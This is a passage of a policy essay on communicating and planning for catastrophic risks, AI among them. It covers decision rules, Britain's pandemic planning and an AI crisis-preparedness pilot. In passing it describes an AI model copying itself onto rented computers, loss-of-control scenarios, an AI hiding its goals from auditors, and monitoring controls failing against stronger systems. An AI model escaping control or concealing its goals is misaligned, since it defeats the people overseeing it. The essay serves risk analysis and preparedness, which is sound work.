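A warning could also do harm by drawing attention away from other problems. In 2023 an editorial in Nature, which Price quotes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today. Breakthrough Journal says fears of extinction have diverted time and attention from the ways people might misuse AI, though it gives no data.

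Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make people less concerned about present harms. In three experiments, 10,800 people saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, and then reported their concerns. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias. All the groups were much more concerned about immediate risks than catastrophic ones. In a University of Zurich statement, Gilardi says that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

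The experiments had people read a few headlines, which is very different from years of news coverage. They also tested individuals, and a person can add a worry more easily than a regulator can add staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments count against the idea that concern about extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. If an agency has ten inspectors and assigns three to extinction risk, seven remain for everything else. Nobody has yet measured how often that happens, or how often alarm about extinction brings in money that present harms would never have attracted.

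*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers another version of the complaint, in which technology executives talk about extinction to keep regulators away from their current products. It accepts that talking only about future systems could distract people, especially if the speaker plays down present harms. But executives can lobby against regulation without mentioning extinction, and companies also show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

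### "Doom forecasts have always failed"

Anyone who looks back on past forecasts of human extinction will find that they all failed, because a correct one would have left no one to look back. This matters because people who remember Ehrlich's failed predictions often conclude that the next prophet of doom will be wrong too. Suppose that a hundred planets are inhabited, and that the population of each has a 50% chance of going extinct. About fifty populations will survive, and all of them will find that no forecast of their extinction has ever come true, but they would be wrong to conclude that the danger had been small. Philosophers disagree about how much our own survival tells us about the risk we have faced.

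People survive smaller disasters, so forecasts of them can be checked, and the results are mixed. The famines Ehrlich predicted didn't happen. About a quarter of tornado warnings are followed by a tornado, which is enough to make sheltering worthwhile. LeClerc notes that almost two and a half days before Hurricane Katrina made landfall, the US National Weather Service predicted where it would hit, yet more than 1,800 people died. People who remember only the famous failures will underestimate how often warnings are right.

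Even a long run of failed warnings may show less than it seems to. If a hundred independent warnings each have a 1% chance of being right, there is a 37% chance that all of them fail, so a hundred failures would be hardly any evidence against forecasters who had said 1% each time. The same failures would be strong evidence against forecasters who had said 10%, because the chance of a hundred failures would then be about 1 in 38,000.

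The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defends a weaker form of the inference in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Most of us hear claims that sperm counts, insects, birth rates or ocean currents are about to collapse. We haven't studied them and can't be sure they're wrong, but we wait for firmer evidence. Otherwise, he says, we would have turned society upside down dozens of times for disasters that never happened. He also thinks this habit sometimes leads people into disaster. When COVID-19 was still confined to China, the media called fears of a pandemic speculative, and the United States was caught unprepared. (Britain did have a pandemic plan, but it was for influenza.)

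If twenty predictions of catastrophe each have an independent 5% chance of being right, there is a 64% chance that at least one is. Ignoring all twenty is therefore dangerous. Responding drastically to all of them would be unaffordable, but examining each one and making inexpensive preparations would not. The failures of earlier predictions are a good reason not to accept a new one on trust, but they can't replace examining it.

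### What certainty can do

Overconfidence matters most when it changes a decision. Suppose a drastic act would prevent ten units of harm if a catastrophe is coming and cause thirty if it isn't. The act is worth doing only if the catastrophe is more than 75% likely. Someone who should be 60% sure but is 99% sure will act when they shouldn't. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the probability is above 1%, the same overconfidence makes no difference, because 60% is already enough to justify it.

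The Indian sterilisations are a documented case of extreme measures in the name of preventing a catastrophe, and there are also religious cases. The leader of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo preached that the end of the world was near, and in 1995 its members killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Most people who are sure of doom never hurt anyone, and such groups have other motives, including obedience and the wish for power, so we can't tell how many of their crimes they would have committed out of certainty alone.

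The idea that warnings make people fatalistic is more of a conjecture. Someone who believes that extinction is certain whatever anyone does has no reason to try to prevent it, but Hoes and Gilardi measured concern and didn't test whether their participants gave up. Soares himself hasn't given up, because he is certain only that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligent AI, which is a reason to stop people building it. A listener who misses the "if" could become fatalistic.

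Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a bank can repay only 30% of its depositors at once, and a rumour of its collapse persuades 40% to withdraw their money, the bank will fail even if it was sound. The forecast of computer failures in 2000 made them less likely, because people believed it and made the repairs. Sarma and colleagues list this problem among the limits of AI forecasting. They also recommend conditional forecasts, which partly address it. An engineer in 1997 could have given a 90% chance of serious failures without repairs and 5% with them. A quiet New Year after the repairs would then have matched her forecast, and her employer would have known how much she expected the repairs to reduce the risk.

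Some people suspect that warnings about AI have been self-fulfilling. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up AGI, by interesting people in the idea and helping the AI company DeepMind get funding. He added that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. This is good evidence that the warnings influenced some founders, but it doesn't show that AI would be much less advanced without them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers a simpler explanation for the recent boom, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment then made people more worried about extinction.

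### Plain warnings and hedged ones

Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, MIRI, thinks hedging is itself dangerous. When Alexander asked why he should fund MIRI instead of more conventional groups, it answered that it had moral clarity. As he describes the dispute, MIRI believes the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might act if someone stated the danger without qualification, while moderates believe caution keeps scientists, companies and officials listening. Both sides say what they really think, and each also happens to believe its message is more persuasive.

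There is a reasonable case for plain speech, because busy people can easily put off acting on "there is a chance of a disaster". LeClerc quotes an American general who told weather scientists in 2013 that he needed "less data and more decision-level information". Sencer's memo led the government to act within two weeks, which a memo reporting a 2–20% chance might not have done.

Describing a danger as certain doesn't guarantee that people will obey the warning. As Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, officials warned residents of "certain death", but according to LeClerc, 40% of the people ordered to leave stayed. Most of them survived, so they had less reason to believe the next warning.

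*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared plain advice with probability forecasts. In each of 100 rounds, players could pay 75 tokens for protection or risk losing 100. The risk averaged 50%, so without a forecast it was better not to pay. Different groups saw the advice, the probability of a loss, both or neither.

| What players saw | Paid when paying was best | Took the risk when that was best |
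|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22% | 77% |
| Plain advice | 62% | 86% |
| Probability | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

Plain advice was better at getting people to stick with what they would normally do. Probabilities worked much better when people needed to depart from it and pay for protection, which is the kind of action a warning of catastrophe is meant to prompt. False alarms made players in every group less willing to follow later warnings, and this effect was largest in the group that saw only advice. A follow-up found little evidence that explaining how the experimenters worked out the advice could replace giving the probability.

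MIRI could object that these players had 100 rounds to learn from small losses, while humanity gets one chance with a superintelligence, and that a warning can't lose its effect through repetition if people hear it only once. That is a fair objection to applying the percentages directly, but people hear warnings about AI repeatedly, with new models and new predicted dates, and they remember when those dates pass uneventfully.

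The results for players who saw both messages suggest that the dispute confuses how plainly someone says what to do with how certain they claim to be about what will happen. A forecaster can tell people to leave the coast tonight while saying the storm has a 30% chance of hitting. Similarly, someone who gives extinction from AI a 30% chance can call for a ban on superintelligence as bluntly as Yudkowsky does without pretending to be sure.

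## Planning for many possible catastrophes at once

Governments have to decide years in advance what equipment to buy, whom to train and which laws to pass, usually without knowing what kind of disaster to expect. The same budget has to cover dangers as different as floods and cyberattacks. Officials usually rank the dangers by estimating how likely each one is and how much harm it would do, then prepare most for those that score highest on both. This works if the estimates are good and the disaster is roughly like the one officials described.

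### Britain's influenza plan

From 2005 until just before COVID-19, British officials rated pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, civil servants told him that the chance of a pandemic was 3% in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and that in a "reasonable worst case" it would kill 750,000 people. Hallett (2024), the retired judge who chairs the official COVID-19 inquiry, quotes this briefing in *Module 1 report*.

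Officials had a separate entry for new infectious diseases other than influenza. In 2019 they put the worst case at 820,000 deaths for influenza and 200 for a new disease. They had modelled the new disease on SARS, a coronavirus that spread in 2002 and 2003, and assumed that basic contact tracing would stop it. An expert committee had called an outbreak like SARS likely but said it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond that, and officials then planned only for an outbreak like SARS.

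Because officials listed only one scenario for each danger, influenza was bound to rank first. A 3% annual chance of 750,000 deaths is 22,500 expected deaths a year, while an outbreak like SARS that kills 200 people adds only 200 even if it happens every year. If officials had also listed a new disease that spreads as widely as influenza, with a 0.5% chance each year of killing 200,000 people, it would have added 1,000 expected deaths a year. That is five times as many as an annual outbreak like SARS.

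Hallett concludes that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She faults officials for letting one scenario, an influenza pandemic, stand for every pandemic, although she thinks influenza is still the greatest risk of its kind. She also rejects the claim by several witnesses that COVID-19 was a "black swan", meaning a disaster that nobody could have foreseen. She notes that SARS and MERS, which are also caused by coronaviruses, had already shown that a larger outbreak was possible.

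Many officials believed that the influenza plan would work for other diseases, and summed this up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". A better plan might have. The government published this one in 2011 and never updated it. Its planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those would die, or about 837,500 people in a population of 67 million. They also assumed that nobody could contain a new virus, so they wrote about how to cope with up to 315,000 extra deaths in fifteen weeks and very little about preventing them. Health officials already used testing, contact tracing and isolation against small outbreaks of dangerous diseases, but nobody had prepared to do this nationwide.

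When COVID-19 arrived, ministers abandoned the plan and ordered a lockdown that nobody had prepared for. They had no guidelines on when to impose one, and the Treasury had never studied how it might affect the economy.

Hancock told the inquiry that the "flawed doctrine" of coping with deaths instead of preventing them did more damage than planning for the wrong virus. He had a motive to blame the plan he had inherited, since he had been health secretary for about eighteen months before the pandemic. But he is probably right, because the plan would have served Britain badly even in a severe influenza pandemic. Planners could have planned for ten more viruses and still failed if they assumed they could not stop any of them from spreading.

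Hallett thinks better preparation might have avoided some of the deaths and costs, though nobody can say how many. The flaws are easier to see now than in 2019, when people in Britain and abroad widely believed the country was among the best prepared in the world. She recommends considering a range of scenarios for each danger, giving less weight to how likely each one is, and reassessing the whole strategy at least every three years.

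Katharine Hammond, who ran the office that produced the risk assessments, told the inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios, and that no government can plan for everything. She preferred to build capabilities that people could adapt quickly. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, agreed that nobody can keep a special response ready for every eventuality, but said that some general capabilities are useful in nearly all of them. It is hard to identify those capabilities without knowing which disaster will come.

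### Deep uncertainty

A town deciding whether to grit its roads can rely on long records of frost. The British estimate of 3% a year came from three pandemics in a century, a record consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 9%. There is no record for an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree about which arguments to use instead.

Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that should produce them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) also includes disagreement about an action's consequences in its definition. For example, two ministers might agree that a dangerous AI has a 10% chance of escaping its developer's control but have no idea whether switching off data centres would stop it.

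*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes two ways that insisting on a forecast in this situation can go wrong. People who can't agree on a forecast may do nothing. Or they may agree on one, become overconfident, and find that their plan fails when the future turns out differently. Britain's influenza plan is a fairly good example of overconfidence. The negotiations that follow a dispute over P(doom) could easily end in inaction.

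### Robust Decision Making

In 1982, as a British fleet sailed towards the Falkland Islands to fight Argentina, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues to predict how the war would go using their computer models of combat. The model builders declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. RAND researchers later developed Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method that uses such models to find which choice of forces would do well in many possible wars, without trying to predict the one that will happen. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes RDM's purpose as improving decisions rather than predictions.

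A health ministry preparing for a new respiratory virus could use it as follows.

1. **List the futures.** Officials write down what they want to achieve, what they could do, and what they don't know. They may not know how deadly the virus will be, how easily it will spread, whether people will be infectious before they feel ill, how long a vaccine will take, or how many people will follow advice. Four possible values for each of these five unknowns give 1,024 combinations, and each combination is a future. Nobody has to say how likely it is.
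2. **Test the options.** A computer works out how each option would perform in every future. One option might be to stockpile influenza drugs and reserve a vaccine factory.
3. **Find where each option fails.** Officials look for what the bad results have in common. The stockpile might fail in nearly every future where people spread the virus before they feel ill and a vaccine takes more than a year.
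4. **Revise.** They might add laboratories that can develop and process tests for any virus, run all 1,024 futures again, and see how much the change helps and what it costs in futures where the virus is mild.
5. **Set signposts.** Officials choose events to watch for and decide beforehand what to do if they occur. A second outbreak of a given size, the trigger that Neustadt and Fineberg wanted in 1976, would have been a signpost for starting vaccinations.

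Step 3 produces the scenarios that matter. British officials chose a scenario and then wrote a plan to fit it, whereas with RDM they would start with a plan and search for scenarios in which it fails. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* explains that participants repeat the cycle until they settle on a strategy.

David Robalino and Robert Lempert used an early version of the method to ask whether governments that tax carbon emissions should also subsidise cleaner technology. They used a model with thirty uncertain inputs to generate 1,611 futures that all matched economic history from 1950 to 2000, but whose emissions differed by up to a factor of ten by the middle of this century. A tax with subsidies did better than a tax alone unless new technology spread easily or climate damage was small, and in those cases it was only slightly worse. The subsidy also had signposts. It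 would end once the technology had won a certain market share, or if it had not reached a minimum share after a certain number of years.

Robalino and Lempert then had a computer search for futures that would overturn their conclusion, and it found none. That is reassuring, but such a search can only find futures that the model can represent. British officials could have run thousands of versions of an influenza pandemic and still missed a coronavirus or failed to question whether anyone could contain a virus.

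### Choosing without probabilities

Once people know how each option performs in each future, they still have to choose one. Suppose a government could respond to a risky new technology by doing nothing, preparing moderately, or halting it completely. The table shows invented losses for each option in three futures, including the cost of the measures. "Regret" is how much more an option loses in a given future than the best option for that future.

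| Option | Mild | Middling | Severe | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Moderate readiness | 5 | 15 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Full halt | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A very cautious government could choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss, a rule called minimax. It would choose the halt, with a worst-case loss of 50, over readiness, with one of 60. Compared with readiness, it would lose 10 less in the severe future, but 45 more in the mild one and 35 more in the middling one.

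Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest, where regret is how much more a government loses than it would have lost with the best option for that future. In a mild future, a government that halted the technology loses 50 when it could have lost nothing, so its regret is 50. In a severe future, a government that did nothing loses 100 when it could have lost 50, so its regret is also 50. Readiness has a regret of 5 in the mild future, 0 in the middling one and 10 in the severe one, so a government using this rule would choose readiness.

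Readiness is also a robust measure, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures, though it may be the best in none. A no-regret measure is worth taking whichever of the considered futures arrives, so it would have to reduce the total loss in all three. Readiness doesn't qualify, because doing nothing is slightly better in the mild future. Better ventilation in hospitals might qualify, since it could pay for itself by preventing ordinary winter infections.

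Whether a plan does "acceptably well" depends on the largest loss the government chooses to accept. If that limit is 55, the halt is acceptable in all three futures and readiness in two. If it is 20, readiness is acceptable in two futures, doing nothing in one and the halt in none.

Both rules can also give odd results. A small change in the worst case can change which option is best under minimax. If the halt has a one-in-five chance of failing, and failure adds the full loss of 100 to the loss from the halt itself, the halt's average loss in the severe future is 70. Readiness then has the smallest worst loss, at 60.

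With minimax regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the others looks best. Suppose the government could also speed the technology up, which would gain 60 in the mild future but lose 70 in the middling one and 150 in the severe one. Speeding up has a greatest regret of 100, so nobody using the rule would pick it. But the possible gain of 60 in the mild future raises the greatest regret of readiness from 10 to 65, and that of doing nothing from 50 to 60. Under the rule, the government should now do nothing. It is hard to see why a rejected option should make readiness a worse idea.

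### How the stakes can decide the result

If the government does have a rough idea of the probabilities, it can choose the option with the lowest expected loss. To keep the sums simple, leave out the middling future and let p be the probability of the severe one. The expected losses are then:

- Do nothing: 100p
- Moderate readiness: 5(1 − p) + 60p, which is 5 + 55p
- Full halt: 50

Readiness is better than doing nothing if p, the chance of the severe future, is above about 11%, and better than the halt if p is below about 82%. So the government doesn't need an exact forecast. One minister could put p at 20% and another at 70%, and both would still choose readiness.

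Now suppose the severe future is much worse, with losses of 1,700 if the government does nothing and 1,000 if it has prepared moderately. The halt still costs 50. Readiness then has the lowest expected loss only if p is between about 0.7% and 4.5%. Above 4.5%, the government should halt the technology.

The next table gives the best choice for several probabilities. The first four are the estimates of AI catastrophe from the superforecasters, the tournament experts, the median AI researcher and the group concerned about AI. These estimates use different definitions of catastrophe and different time frames, and the losses are invented, so the table is not evidence about which AI policy is right.

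| Chance of the severe future | Original losses | Larger losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 3% | Do nothing | Moderate readiness |
| 10% | Do nothing | Full halt |
| 25% | Moderate readiness | Full halt |
| 90% | Full halt | Full halt |

With the original losses, the superforecasters, the experts and the median researcher would all do nothing, although their probability estimates differ by a factor of 26. With the larger losses, each would choose a different option. The loss assigned to the severe future can therefore affect the choice more than its estimated probability does. Setting that loss is largely a moral judgment, since it depends partly on whether future generations count.

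This problem remains even if a government doesn't use probabilities. With the larger losses, the greatest regret of readiness rises to 950 while the halt's stays at 50, so a government that minimises its greatest regret would also switch to the halt. It would switch once readiness lost more than 100 in the severe future.

The result also depends on how well readiness works. If readiness reduced the loss in the severe future from 1,700 to 100, rather than to 1,000, it would have the lowest expected loss for any probability between about 0.3% and 47%.

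### A pilot for AI crises

Defence planners and emergency managers often start from what a government must be able to do. In this approach, called capability-based planning, they take a set of scenarios, work out what each would require, and look for abilities that many of the scenarios share. One scenario might be an unreleased AI model copying itself onto rented computers. Without knowing how likely this is, planners can ask who would notice it, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to make the company renting out the computers switch them off.

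*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., August 2026) describes a small pilot of this approach for AI. The pilot covered four classes of crisis: people losing control of an AI, a small group using AI to concentrate power, AI combined with biological weapons, and AI combined with cyberattacks.

The team wanted the scenarios to differ as much as possible, so for each class they picked three questions with two possible answers and looked for a scenario to fit each combination of answers. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three questions give eight combinations, so four classes could have up to 32 scenarios. The library had 28 or 29 (the paper gives both figures). If several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team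 used the most severe.

They also listed 65 capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as cutting off an AI system that people are already using. For every capability and scenario, raters answer five questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it help, on a scale of 1 to 3?
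- How much harm would using it do to others, on a scale of 1 to 3?

A government can use these ratings to rank the capabilities by whatever rule it prefers. The pilot compared five rules. Under each one, a capability's score was the share of scenarios in which it met the rule's conditions.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | it helps at least partly and doesn't do severe harm |
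| Decisive only | it changes the course of the crisis and doesn't do severe harm |
| Do no harm | it helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | it helps at least partly and nothing can replace it |
| Worst case | the same as load-bearing, counting only scenarios that threaten human existence |

Two capabilities, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. If this holds up, a government could start building them before its ministers agree on how likely a catastrophe is or how cautious to be.

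The exception was the scoring rule that counts only decisive capabilities. Under that rule, cutting off AI systems already in use scored highest. It was decisive in 32% of the scenarios, or about nine, compared with 4%, or about one, for mobilising institutions. Coordination helps in almost every crisis but rarely ends one, while cutting off an AI system is needed less often but matters much more in the crises that require it.

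The pilot also suggests that some crises need more preparation than others. Governments could improvise much of the response to a biological attack or a cyberattack using institutions they already have. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was 38% for biological crises and 36% for cyberattacks, but 62% for loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, and by the team's definition the response fails if any one is missing. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 28%. Improving one of them to 99% would raise that to just 31%.

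Mengesha and colleagues don't claim that these results are reliable. They had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each one. The raters were team members, who had to guess how well governments would do things that no government has tried. Only seven scenarios threatened human existence, so the worst-case ranking rests on very little data. The team says it considers the specific ranking tentative and means the pilot to show what the method could do with many more experts.

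They also list limitations that adding more experts wouldn't fix. Their ratings cover what governments need but not what any particular government already has. The method also doesn't cover when to invest in a capability or when to use it.

Some of that could come from a registry that Mengesha proposes in his earlier paper. A public authority would publish AI scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, government agencies, and operators of power grids and other essential services would each file how they would respond and what would trigger their response. Some AI companies already make similar conditional commitments about their own models. Officials could compare the answers and might discover, for example, that a cloud company would wait for a government order before shutting down a customer's computers, while the agency responsible expected the company to act by itself. People can find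 and fix such a misunderstanding even if they disagree about how likely the crisis is.

However, companies that file honest plans and publish their triggers lose some freedom to change their minds, while everyone shares the benefits of a coordinated response. Mengesha expects companies to resist for that reason and suggests rewards for good plans, or bonds that companies would forfeit if they failed to act. He also warns that badly set triggers would again lead to false alarms and missed warnings.

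### Scenarios as hidden probabilities

Critics can say that planning with scenarios only hides the probabilities. In the example with three futures, a government that leaves out the severe one is treating its probability as zero. The worst losses are then 40 from doing nothing, 15 from readiness and 50 from the halt, so minimax favors readiness over the halt. Minimax would also favor readiness if the government added a fourth future, in which officials use the powers they need for a halt to keep themselves in office and the halt causes a loss of 200. In both cases, people change the answer by deciding which futures are plausible enough to include, even though nobody states a probability.

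Counting scenarios has the same effect. Suppose a library has seven scenarios in each of four classes. A capability that helps in every cyberattack scenario and no others scores 25%. If a team that worries about cyberattacks writes seven more cyberattack scenarios, the score rises to 40%, although the risks haven't changed. The United States made roughly this mistake when it drew up a national list of emergency capabilities in the 2000s. Twelve of the fifteen scenarios it was based on involved terrorism, so the list favored capabilities for dealing with terrorists.

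Mengesha and colleagues accept the criticism. Without explicit weights, they write, the mix of scenarios in the library acts as a weighting, but adding weights brings back the predictions the method is meant to avoid. They therefore make the choices openly, fixing the yes-or-no questions first and then filling every combination. This makes it harder for a team to fill its library with a favorite danger. But somebody still has to choose the four classes and the questions, and preferring the most severe scenario for each combination tilts the library towards disaster. When the team compared its scenarios with five possible worlds the British government had described for 2030, every scenario fitted at least two of the worlds, but only about 14% of the scenarios fitted the one in which AI develops slowly. An official who expects slow progress would therefore have good reason to want a different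 library.

RDM handles this better by bringing in probabilities at the end. Officials first find out which futures make a plan fail, then ask how likely those futures would have to be before another plan became preferable. In the original example, they would have to decide only whether the probability of the severe future is between 11% and 82%. That is much easier than agreeing on an exact probability, though it helps less when the range is as narrow as 0.7% to 4.5%.

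### When general readiness is not enough

General emergency capabilities may fail in the catastrophe that people fear most. A well-run crisis centre would help in a flood, a pandemic or a cyberattack. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that it couldn't help against a superintelligence, because the AI would have won before anyone could organise a response. On their view, a government that spends ten years improving its emergency response has prepared for other AI crises but not for the one that kills everybody, and may feel safer than it should.

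The pilot offers some support for this. The most widely useful capabilities were rarely decisive. Only the capabilities for containing AI were needed in existential scenarios but not in lesser catastrophes. These involve cutting off computing power, models, systems in use and the infrastructure they depend on. A government that chose only what helps in most scenarios could easily leave AI containment until last. It would do better to build general capabilities along with a few specific ones for the worst case.

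Even that assumes people will have time to respond. All the capabilities in the pilot are for use in a crisis, so they can't replace measures that stop anyone from building a dangerous system. Britain's planners similarly prepared to treat the sick and bury the dead but not to stop the virus.

### Choosing within a budget

Governments with limited budgets still have to decide which dangers matter most, though general readiness is attractive partly because it seems to avoid that argument. Hallett wants officials to plan for unlikely events too, but they can't prepare fully for all of them, and any government would face the staff shortage that Hammond complained of in her office.

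Ratings like those in the pilot don't determine how to divide the money. The authors describe their result as an ordering, not an allocation of resources. The scale for harm to others also puts every purely financial cost in the lowest category, so a capability that costs £1 million and one that costs £10 billion could receive the same rating.

Some useful steps require few enough resources that governments can take them without first ranking the risks. Mengesha and colleagues recommend deciding now which institution would lead the response to each kind of AI crisis, and checking whether officials have working contacts at AI companies and in allied governments. They point out that governments built such networks of contacts only after the 2007–08 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had begun.

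Larger programmes can't all go ahead. Suppose there are 28 scenarios and two programmes that cost the same. The first prevents 2 units of harm in each of 25 scenarios. The second prevents 100 units in one of the other three and none in the rest. If we simply count the scenarios in which each programme helps, the first is ahead by 25 to 1. But if every scenario is equally likely, the second prevents twice as much harm on average, 3.6 units against 1.8. If its scenario is only a tenth as likely as each of the others, the second prevents about 0.4 units on average and becomes the worse choice. A government that can afford only one of these programmes therefore has to estimate, at least roughly, how likely that scenario is.

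## AI policies and the probabilities they depend on

Under the cost–loss rule, people with very different estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe can support the same policy if it is cheap enough. They are much more likely to disagree about an expensive one.

### What opponents agree on

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published in the same month as *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July 2025 people from both sides met for two days and tried to find something about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed. They were surprised to fail. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher at the workshop, drafted a statement of what they had in common, and Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published it with him in November. In the Asterisk essay,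 they agree that:

- AI companies should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine AI systems during training as well as at the end of it.
- The law should protect whistleblowers, and outside researchers who test AI systems for dangers.
- Governments should have enough technical experts to follow what the companies are doing.
- Nobody should let today's AI systems run nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions by themselves.
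- People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, because nobody has solved alignment and tests will miss some failures.
- Very rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The two sides can support these measures for different reasons. Kokotajlo might want an auditor to check whether an AI is hiding its goals, while Narayanan might want the same auditor to check whether the AI is reliable enough for a hospital to use.

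The measures are also cheap compared with the possible loss. Suppose the United States spends $200 million a year on auditors and government experts, and they remove 1% of the risk of human extinction. At $7 million a life, the deaths of 330 million Americans would be a loss of $2,310 trillion, so the spending is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is above about 1 in 11,500 over ten years. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is well above that threshold, at about 1 in 2,000 per decade. If the auditors removed only 0.01% of the risk, the threshold would rise to about 0.9% per decade, and the superforecasters' estimate would not justify the spending on its own. But most of the measures also help against fraud, cyberattacks and ordinary malfunctions, which is another reason to fund them.

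The agreement does not extend to AI systems more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that alignment is helpful but that other controls, such as monitoring an AI and limiting what it can access, will provide much of the protection. The *AI 2027* team agrees about weaker systems but expects those controls to fail against stronger ones. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the team compares the problem to espionage. Good passwords will keep out most criminals, but an intelligence agency also has to make sure that its own staff aren't working for the enemy.

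They also disagree about whether such systems are coming soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need to learn from real-world use for a long time, which would limit the speed of progress. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think AI could speed up its own development inside a company, with little need for the outside world. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that the normal-technology view will have failed if strong AGI is in use within the next decade. Both groups are looking for measurements that would show earlier which of them is right.

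### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from AI wherever it comes from. They divide the possible measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Good whatever AI becomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting democracy's foundations | A free press, fair labour markets | Yes |
| Building the ability to respond | Research on AI risks, government expertise, transparency rules | Yes |
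| Direct defences | Early warning systems, incident reports, AI tools for people who defend computer networks | Yes |
| Spreading AI and control over it | Open models, competition, several regulators | No |

Open models let more people build defences and make it harder for a few companies to hold all the power, but they could put a superintelligence beyond anyone's control. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments can avoid this conflict by compromising. They advise governments to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government that changed its mind could restrict only later models, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

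They expect restrictions to fail for several reasons. The methods for building powerful AI are widely known, and the cost keeps falling. If everyone relies on a few approved models, a flaw in one affects everyone, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread quickly because so many people used Windows. For biological weapons, they would rather guard the steps after an attacker has the information, such as buying materials and ordering synthetic DNA. Those defences would also work against an attacker who had never used AI.

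In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that more extraordinary restrictions need stronger justification. A restriction is more extraordinary if it acts on harms that haven't happened, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. One example is a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. The government also tried to restrict encryption, which later became the basis of online banking.

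These cases show that governments often restrict too much when a technology is new. They are a weaker guide to extinction risks, because neither bomb recipes nor encryption could have killed everyone, which limited the harm from restricting too little.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience is hard to put into practice because it requires lawmakers, agencies, hospitals, power companies and many others to act together, and the US federal government is bad at organising this. When they wrote, in the first half of 2026, it had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as auditing. Restricting a handful of companies is much easier, so a critic could accept that resilience would be better if governments did it well, and still prefer restrictions because governments might actually carry them out.

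### Preparing for speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a speculative risk, because the true risk may be zero and we could find out through research whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observations soon ruled that out. They contrast such risks with nuclear war, because more observation probably won't settle whether a nuclear war will happen.

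The AI Futures Project doubts that the line is so clear. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor count the erosion of social trust among the real risks of AI, though nobody has a precise model of whether that will happen either.

The project's more important objection is that governments should prepare for risks even when they are speculative. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about COVID-19. Some people saw cases growing exponentially and expected a pandemic. Others thought that very bad outcomes are rare and that too much about the virus was unproven. The project argues that the second group was wrong to treat an uncertain danger as if it were certain not to happen. COVID-19 favors this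 argument, and the project also mentions a counterexample, the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. It argues only that people should use their best estimate instead of waiting for certainty.

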